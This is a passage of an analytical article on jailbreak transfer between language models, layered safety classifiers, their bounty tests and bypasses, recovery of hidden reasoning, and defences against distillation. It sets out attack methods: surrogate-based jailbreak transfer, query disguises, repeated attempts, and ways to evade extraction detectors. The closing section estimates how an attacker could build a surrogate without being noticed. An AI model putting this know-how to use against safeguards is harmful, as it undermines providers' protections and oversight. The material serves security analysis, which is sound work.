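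The same freedom left Carlini and colleagues with an unknown matrix G after they had extracted a model's last layer. Gupta and colleagues calculated what happens when a random rotation separates two networks' internal vectors. If θ is the angle between the direction that does most harm in the first network and the matching direction in the second, then

harm to the second network / harm to the first = cos θ

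In a network of width H, the typical size of this ratio is about √(2 / (πH)), or 1.2% for a width of 4,096. Half the time, the change would push the second network's score in the opposite direction. The researchers acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation.

The researchers argue that a picture acts like a change to a model's internal vectors, because each model's connector converts pictures in its own way. Words are an input that all the models share. To test this, they prepared text jailbreaks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others, without sending any pictures. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and the attacks appeared to transfer better to models built on the same language model. The vision network made little or no difference.

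Researchers tested an attack that replaces words with vectors inserted directly into a language model. The attack mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models of the same width, but it transferred consistently among 13 models they had made by briefly fine-tuning one Llama model on different data.

A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls this geometric alignment "the deciding mechanism". But the choice of attack matters too. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports pictures that did transfer between models. It attributes earlier failures to a loss with many sharp peaks and valleys, which led the search to pictures that worked only on the surrogate. Pictures found using a smoother loss transferred better, much as Demontis and colleagues had found for simple classifiers.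 Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, likewise found that text attacks transferred poorly when they fitted the surrogate's parameters too closely.

### Which likeness predicts transfer

How accurately a model performs the target's task is a poor guide to whether attacks prepared on that model will work on the target. He and colleagues made copies of a news classifier that were almost equally accurate, but attacks transferred from them to the original at very different rates.

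A shared architecture helps somewhat more, as experiments with He's copies and Papernot's surrogates showed, but it isn't enough for every attack. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data, varying only the random elements of training. Altered pictures transferred well between the classifiers, but changes to their internal layers mostly did not.

Common ancestry is a better predictor of whether an attack transfers, as long as the models have not been trained separately for long. The 13 fine-tuned Llama models had undergone at most 800 training steps. In Schaeffer's experiment, two more passes through the same data removed most of the effect of a picture. Ancestry seems to matter because related models start with the same internal vectors, which gradually diverge with further training.

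Similar internal representations are therefore the best-supported predictor of whether an attack transfers, but different attacks need different kinds of similarity. Rotating a model's representations doesn't affect Angell's measure, because each prompt keeps the same neighbours. This makes the measure suitable for text attacks, which enter every model as words. Gupta and colleagues used one measure that is unaffected by rotation and another that is affected. Some independently developed models scored as high as 0.99 out of 1 on the first measure but below 0.05 on the second. The fine-tuned Llama models scored above 0.9 on both. An attack on internal vectors needs the similarity captured by the second measure, which independently developed models seem to lack.

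Similarity between models does not fully explain transfer, because some attacks and some requests transfer more easily than others. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) identified three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether text added to the end of a request transfers. At least one of these properties depends on the original request, without the added text.

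An attacker can't measure a closed model's internal representations, so they have to prepare attacks on its public parent model or on a student model distilled from it. Using the parent helps if the service runs a lightly modified public model, but LLMmap often fails to identify the parent of a fine-tuned model. Distillation needs only the target's answers, so researchers could repeat Angell's experiment on a closed model with its owner's permission. They would train one student on the closed model's harmless answers and another on an unrelated model's, then compare how often jailbreaks prepared on each student worked on the closed model.

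## Attacks on a model surrounded by safety classifiers

The experiments on transfer between language models tested each model by itself. A safeguard pipeline typically works in four steps:

1. An input classifier, which is a separate AI model, reads the request and can block it.
2. The main model, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, answers or declines.
3. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off.
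4. Account monitoring searches past traffic for signs of misuse, and the provider can close suspicious accounts.

A surrogate for the main model helps an attacker with the second step but reveals little about the classifiers, which have their own weights and training data.

### Three checks that each miss half the attacks

Suppose the input classifier, the model and the output classifier each let half of all attacks through. If their errors are independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose an attacker has copied the model so well that the original never refuses what the attacker sends. The success rate doubles to 25%, but the two classifiers still stop the other 75%.

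In practice the checks tend to miss the same attacks, because a well-disguised attack is more likely to get past every check. Suppose half the attacks are well disguised and pass each check 80% of the time, while the other half are crude and pass each check 20% of the time. Each check still lets half of all attacks through, but (0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26% now get past all three. If the same attacks passed every check, the rate would be 50%, and the second and third checks would block no further attacks.

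An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 74% chance of producing at least one success. Account monitoring helps by limiting how many failed attempts an attacker can make.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its pipeline than most developers have. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

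A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers create more examples by translating and rephrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques. They fine-tune smaller or equally large language models on the resulting examples and ordinary harmless text. To block a new kind of content, they change the rules and generate new examples.

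After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the service stops the answer at the third token. A single high estimate ends the answer, even if later estimates would have been low. By the end of training, the classifier therefore learns from the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one.

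### Thousands of hours of attempts

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and estimated that the 183 who actively took part spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours in total. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report. The researchers told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit after learning which answers had counted.

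None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Across all their reports, the best tester got answers to six questions that were about as detailed as the unguarded model's. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but only because the service sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. This mistake was in the software around the model, so a copy of the model would not have revealed it.

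The prototype was too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that needed less computation, using a larger list of permitted content, and tested them on artificially generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The test included 5,681 attempts that used techniques not in the training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers caused about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

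A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the defence the way people can. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a guarded version of Claude over one week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams won a total of $55,000, and that one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

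Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the first group of testers.

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| The model's safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these prompts. If the layers' errors were independent, an attacker who used a perfect copy of the model to overcome its refusals would have raised the success rate only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. However, the testers had written their prompts to get past the whole pipeline, so the model's own training may matter more against other attacks.

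### Cheaper classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the exchange classifier had to read only suspicious conversations. In the final system, a linear probe replaced the smaller classifier. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the internal vectors that the main model has already produced, which takes almost no extra computation.

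If the probe's score is high enough, the service calls an external classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the external classifier worked better together than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, so they made the same errors less often. An attacker with only a surrogate model also can't calculate the probe's exact score, because that score depends on the real model's internal vectors.

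The table compares how the systems performed when people tested them. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
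| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute than the 2025 system, adding roughly 1% by Anthropic's estimate, compared with 23.7%. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in the three newer systems combined over 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate.

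Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. The drop from the earlier design in the table is about a third.

No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system with substantial effort and automated tools. Government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have also found universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it used to improve its defences.

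Disguising a question to get it past the classifiers can make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises that had passed the classifiers to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. A count of attacks that pass the classifiers therefore overstates how many give the attacker a correct answer.

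### A bypass that shut down a live model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much stricter classifiers than its earlier models had. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. According to SC Media, a public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones. Other outside testers found a handful more.

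Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That figure covers only the reported technique and does not predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

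Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the jailbreak as a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic replies that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Both can be right, because a filter can fail without increasing the harm an attacker can do. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that gives the lowest rating to a bypass that offers no capability beyond existing tools.

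Strict filters also inconvenienced ordinary users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, almost all biology questions were blocked and sent to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

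### An independent test pipeline

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute built their own test pipeline from downloadable models. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that their attack succeeded 71% of the time when they had access to this pipeline and 33% of the time when they prepared the attack without access to the target.

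These rates may not hold for a commercial service. McKenzie and colleagues point out that their models were probably much smaller than those in production. Their best filter was an ordinary language model given instructions and a few examples, whereas Anthropic trains its filters on large amounts of synthetic data. A commercial pipeline might therefore be harder to attack.

Their pipeline also had an advantage over a commercial one, because the researchers allowed it to block 15% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would turn away 150,000 of them, compared with 500 at a rate of 0.05%. Reaching a tolerable rate would have required less strict filters, which would probably have let more attacks through. The researchers did not measure how much either difference matters, so attacks could succeed more or less often against a commercial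 pipeline than against theirs. They also tested only English questions about weapons.

The 33% figure is more relevant to an outsider attacking a closed service. McKenzie and colleagues call it "initial evidence" in *STACK* that an attack is feasible without any access to the target. It suggests that keeping a pipeline secret reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### What a provider can keep secret

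A provider can keep its classifiers' weights, training data and thresholds secret. It can also return a plain refusal instead of a classifier's numerical score, for the same reason that Proofpoint's customers could remove the scores from email headers. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security.

McKenzie and colleagues also recommend that providers hide which layer blocked a request by giving every refusal the same format and response time. Their 71% estimate is for attackers who know which layer blocked a request. They advise against using a publicly available model as a filter, since anyone could study it in private.

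But honest customers need some of this information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, the API names the policy area that triggered it. A developer can use this to tell a mistaken block from a justified one, and can usually get an answer by sending the request to another Claude model.

Anthropic tried more secrecy with Fable 5 and gave it up within days. One safeguard silently made the model's answers worse for people who asked for help developing advanced language models. After users objected that they could no longer trust the answers, the company made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

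### Why outsiders rarely test live pipelines

A researcher who tries to get forbidden answers from a live service usually breaks its rules. AWS publishes a sample refusal for Fable 5 in which the service blocks a request under Anthropic's Usage Policy. Without permission, the researcher risks losing the account before making enough attempts to calculate a success rate.

Researchers can get permission through bounty programmes, but the company decides who takes part and what counts as success. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak in biology and shows its test questions only to accepted participants, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check the grading. Checking matters because Sharma and colleagues found that some testers in the first programme scored well with long answers that were less useful than their scores suggested.

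Disclosure periods also delay results, so the tested version of a system may no longer exist by the time a result appears. In July 2025, McKenzie and colleagues said they had begun testing production systems such as Claude 4 Opus and would share more only after the companies had time to respond.

Government testers get more access than the public. Anthropic has given them unreleased configurations and data about its classifiers, but outsiders mostly learn the results from the company's summaries. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the UK institute could not test the newest model before its release.

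Even a test that anyone could repeat would soon be out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June and its biology classifier in August, then released Fable 5.1 in September. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* raises the same problem with measuring the model's abilities, because a score with the classifiers on applies to a system that keeps changing, and a score without them applies to one that the public can't use.

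## How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict copying in 2026

Safety classifiers block harmful answers, but a rival company can copy much of a model's ability from harmless ones. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added separate defences against customers who train other models on Claude's and GPT's outputs.

### The campaigns that Anthropic described

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities.

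| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company collected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, politically safe versions of sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies got access through resellers, which spread their traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

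The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which would hardly stand out on a business account. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. This also creates a pattern of requests that the provider can look for. Anthropic says it saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of one request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

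Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies. It says the metadata for Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post contains no logs or account records, so outsiders can't check these claims.

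Google and OpenAI made similar accusations at about the same time. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that all three companies had reported distillation by Chinese firms and considered it a breach of their terms of service. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

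The accusations continued after February. By the autumn, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). One appears to be Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which Anthropic says copied cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3.

### Denials and doubts

In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims.

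Other critics accept that distillation happens but question whether it is theft. *The distillation panic*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects by someone who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, calls distillation a standard technique and its use on closed APIs a long-standing grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models, for example, are largely distilled from Chinese downloadable models. The article also says that Elon Musk's xAI turned out to have been distilling OpenAI's models. *Distilling the arguments down* compares the AI companies' complaint to the one authors and publishers make when AI companies use their work without permission to build competing products.

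These objections are about whether copying is fair, not whether the campaigns took place. But the evidence for the campaigns comes almost entirely from the companies that say they were copied. If another company's model answers like Claude, that alone is weak evidence that the company trained it on Claude's answers.

In all the accusations, the alleged aim was to build a more capable model cheaply. None involves using a copy to prepare an attack on Claude or GPT. Anthropic and OpenAI worry instead that a copy would have the original's skills without its safeguards, so an attacker could use it directly against someone else. OpenAI gives the example of a copied model that helps with cyberattacks the original would have refused to support. An attacker with such a copy would have less reason to attack the original.

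### Why companies want the hidden reasoning

Providers usually show customers only a summary of a reasoning model's intermediate steps, or hide them entirely. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026, explains that the full reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes it especially valuable for training. A student model that sees the working of a long calculation, and not just the resulting number, can learn what steps the teacher took and how it corrected its mistakes.

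OpenAI tested how much the reasoning adds by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the post, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better when they had less.

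The advantage of hidden reasoning therefore seems real but limited. OpenAI measured the students' skill but not how closely their mistakes matched the teacher's, so the study doesn't show whether training on hidden reasoning would produce a better surrogate for preparing attacks.

### How researchers recovered it

The model needs its earlier hidden reasoning to continue a conversation. Many services send this reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, which the program sends back with the next message, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

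In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be made to reveal reasoning that the companies had encrypted. A company's own models can read the encrypted blocks, and some had weaker safeguards than the model that produced the reasoning, so the researchers could recover the text without breaking the encryption. The length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the service had reported. This does not prove that every word was right, but it makes it unlikely that the models had invented a short summary.

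The researchers ran their tests in early July and told the companies before publishing. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI confirmed the flaws.

The researchers described four kinds of abuse. One was distillation, and another was the theft of passwords and personal data from conversation logs that developers had posted online without realising what the encrypted blocks contained. The other two, obtaining harmful text through the hidden reasoning and hiding instructions for a model inside a reasoning block, come closer to an attack on the model itself. In these two cases, the flaw that leaked information also let an attacker make the live model fail without first training a copy.

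OpenAI says a campaign to extract its models' reasoning began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together. It did not say how many requests succeeded.

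### Tying reasoning to its conversation and account

Anthropic responded by limiting where an encrypted block works. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether a customer has returned a block with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, unless the customer has let it discard the reasoning and continue. Editing earlier messages had been a common way to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning.

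The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

On four of these models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. Accounts in the same organisation are linked automatically. If an unlinked account sends the block, the API removes the reasoning and answers without returning an error. This protects people who post their logs online, and it also makes collected blocks less useful to a distiller after Anthropic has closed the account that produced them.

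OpenAI built similar limits into GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed it. Older OpenAI models, which have weaker protection, can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

Honest developers also edit conversations. A program that works on a task for hours may shorten old messages to save space, or add and remove tools. Anthropic says such programs may need changes, and offers its own ways to shorten conversations and switch tools. A developer who instead lets the API discard Claude's reasoning can pay for many more output tokens, because Claude continues without it.

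### Classifiers, bans and bills

Both companies also try to recognise extraction attempts. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning, and runs separate classifiers on requests and answers. The answer classifiers also check what the model sends to other tools, since hidden reasoning could leak there.

A second layer of defence targets groups of accounts. OpenAI searches for signs that accounts are working together, acts against the whole network after confirming a violation, and shares its findings with other developers. It says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. Anthropic closed tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

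Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block. The charge applies only where the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It targets people who keep trying requests until one gets through. One lab sent Anthropic 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Under the new rule, such a search would cost money even if every trick failed.

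The filters will sometimes block and charge honest customers too. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### How much less the attackers get

The companies' own figures show a large improvement.

| Company | What it measured | Before | After |
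|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | not given | 10 to 100 times fewer |
| OpenAI | success in recovering reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | success in recovering reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic announced its figure on 12 October. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, gives the same figure as a reduction of 90% to 99%. Anthropic also says its system is about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

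Anthropic's token total leaves out any distillation its tools missed. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will last. The company says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them.

Some distillers may also have switched to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5 but switched to an older Claude model and another lab's model when the safeguards spoiled its data. According to IBTimes UK, The Information cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its rules. Nobody has published technical evidence for this claim. If the report is true, some of the copying moved from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's, and total copying fell by less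 than Anthropic's figures suggest.

OpenAI's figures come from a test in which six attacking models adapted their requests to the system's responses. The "before" results are for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and the "after" results are for GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones, so the change of model may account for some of the difference.

If July's 16,000 requests had succeeded at the rates in OpenAI's first test, they would have yielded 8,640 pieces of hidden reasoning at 54.0% and only 32 at 0.2%, far too few to train a competitive model. But even at 0.2%, someone who needed just one piece would have an 86% chance of getting it within 1,000 independent attempts, if the account stayed active that long.

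A low average success rate can also hide an attack that works reliably. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack works once in 500 attempts, or that one attack in 500 always works. In the second case, an attacker who found the working attack could reuse it until the provider noticed. Fast bans and charges for blocked requests therefore matter even when the average is very low.

### A benchmark of attacks and defences

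Neither company has let outsiders test these measures under controlled conditions, but academic researchers have tested similar ideas on downloadable models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model through its text answers. Each attack trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion, using up to 1,000 queries.

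The researchers measured accuracy on six sets of test questions. They also scored how similar the surrogate's answers were to the target's, with higher scores meaning greater similarity.

| Attack | How the surrogate learns | Accuracy | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | copies the target's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | learns to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
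| Model Leeching | copies only the part that answers the question | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | copies answers to generated and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | compares the target's answers with its own over several rounds | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | trains against a network that tells the two models apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching produced one of the most accurate surrogates, which was also the least similar to the target model. This again suggests that a surrogate can have high accuracy but low fidelity, although similar wording is only a rough measure of fidelity.

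The comparison leaves out the small model's accuracy before it learned anything from the target. Raising the query budget from 100 to 10,000 barely changed SeqKD's accuracy and made its answers less similar to the target's. Most of the surrogates' ability probably came from their original training, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much the attacks extracted.

Liu and colleagues then tested ten defences on a pair of Qwen models. Three of the defences change the target's answers to make them less useful for training. The first had a clear effect on QEDKS but almost none on SeqKD or SODA, the second had mixed results, and the third reduced performance more consistently but only modestly.

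Three more defences hide a statistical mark in the answers, which is meant to carry over to a surrogate so that the owner can recognise the copy. The marks often did not survive training. A tenth defence, which uses test questions to compare a suspect model with the target, did not reliably rank copies above unrelated models.

The researchers also tried two attacks that adapt to the marks, in which the attacker paraphrases the answers or translates them into French and back before training on them. Surrogates trained on the marked answers had similarity scores of 0.33 to 0.38. Paraphrasing reduced these to 0.14 to 0.17, and translation to less than 0.09. Translation also lowered accuracy from 56–60% to about 50%. Rewriting weakened one of the marks, but the other two had left no reliable signal even before rewriting.

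The remaining three defences look for suspicious queries, and how well they worked depended on how the attacker chose its queries. Two of the detectors recognised QEDKS, whose questions follow templates. SeqKD drew its questions from a public pool that included real conversations with chatbots, and the detectors could hardly tell its questions from ordinary traffic.

### Detecting copying from a whole batch of requests

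One of those detectors comes from an overlapping team. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, argue that each request in an extraction attack may look harmless while the batch as a whole does not. Their detector works as follows:

1. The provider collects past requests from ordinary customers, and a small language model turns each one into a vector.
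2. The detector compares pairs of ordinary batches and records how much they differ by chance. It sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of these differences fall below it.
3. It compares each new batch with 20 ordinary ones and raises an alarm if the average difference is above the threshold.

The difference between two batches depends on the average similarity between their requests:

difference = similarity within batch 1 + similarity within batch 2 − 2 × similarity between the batches

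Suppose ordinary requests have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other, while requests in a new batch average 0.40 to each other and 0.32 to the ordinary ones. The difference is 0.30 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.32) = 0.06. For another ordinary batch, it would be about zero.

The researchers tested batches of 1,500 requests from four kinds of extraction attack, mixed with different amounts of ordinary traffic. They also adapted older detectors to the same task, including PRADA, which was designed for images.

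| Detector | False alarms | Detected at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Distance from typical requests | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% |

The rate of false alarms matters a great deal here. A service with a million ordinary requests a day would have 667 batches. The new detector would raise about two false alarms a day, and the second detector about 95. (The new detector's rate is well below the 5% one might expect from the threshold, probably because it averages over 20 comparisons.)

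In one test, attackers who chose more ordinary-looking queries lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of traffic. At 10%, the detector still caught every batch. The accuracy of the attackers' copies at judging whether film reviews were positive also fell from 76% to 67%.

The detector needs a clean record of ordinary traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of that record, its false alarm rate rose to 63%, and it caught almost no batches with the same share of attack queries. A provider that had unknowingly hosted a large distillation campaign might have a record contaminated this way.

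The detector also works poorly on small batches, so someone who sends only a few dozen queries gives it very little data. On five of the test cases, with 5% attack traffic, it caught 74% of batches of 1,500 requests but only 1% of batches of 100.

### Answers that are hard to learn from

A provider that cannot identify distillers could try to make its answers less useful for distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing how a model picks its words, so that the text still leads to the right answer but harms a student model trained on it. Wallace and colleagues tried the same idea for translations in 2020.

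The researchers tested the method on two collections of maths problems and compared it with ordinary random sampling, adjusted so that the teacher was equally accurate in both cases. In a talk about *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of them said that when the teacher was about 80% accurate, students trained on ordinary answers reached 62% accuracy and students trained on the altered answers reached about 45%.

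The altered reasoning mostly read normally but contained strange fragments, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren and money. The speaker expected that a distiller could filter them out. This method of altering reasoning had almost no effect on two of the attacks that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested, so its success depends on how the copier trains the student.

Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards of this general kind, which would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. It has since put more emphasis on hiding Claude's reasoning. A provider that hides its model's reasoning can alter only the final answers, where customers would more easily notice strange fragments.

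### Someone who needs less than a full copy

An attacker who only wants a surrogate model for preparing jailbreaks needs much less data than a company that wants to compete with Claude. Angell and colleagues made one model more similar to another using 52,000 harmless answers, about 0.3% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. Collecting that many would take 78 accounts at 670 exchanges per account, but a single business account could do it over a few weeks without seeming unusual.

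Most of the new measures would not affect this attacker. Protecting hidden reasoning would not stop the method, because it used ordinary final answers. A filter for extraction attempts would be unlikely to block the queries, and the attacker would not be charged for any it did block. At a service with a million requests a day, 52,000 queries spread over 30 days would make up 0.17% of the traffic, far below the 5% at which the traffic detector missed two batches in five. Even if the provider examined the account by itself, the queries would resemble the ordinary questions that the detectors missed in the benchmark.

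Hidden marks would not help either, even if they survived training. The owner can use them to accuse a company that releases a similar model, but an attacker can keep a surrogate on a private computer where nobody will inspect it.

Altering answers is a more promising defence because it affects everyone who trains on them, including those the provider never detects. In Wallace's experiments, altered translations made attacks less likely to transfer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy and similarity of their surrogates, but not whether attacks developed on the surrogates worked on the target. It is therefore unknown whether today's versions of this defence would also reduce transfer between chatbots.

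An attacker who wants only a few facts about a model is even harder to catch. LLMmap identifies the model behind an application with eight queries, too few to be detected by any method that looks for unusual volumes of traffic. Carlini and colleagues needed millions of queries to get the exact weights of ada's last layer, and a detector might notice those. But the 2024 restrictions on logit bias are a more direct obstacle, because they apply no matter how many accounts the attacker has.
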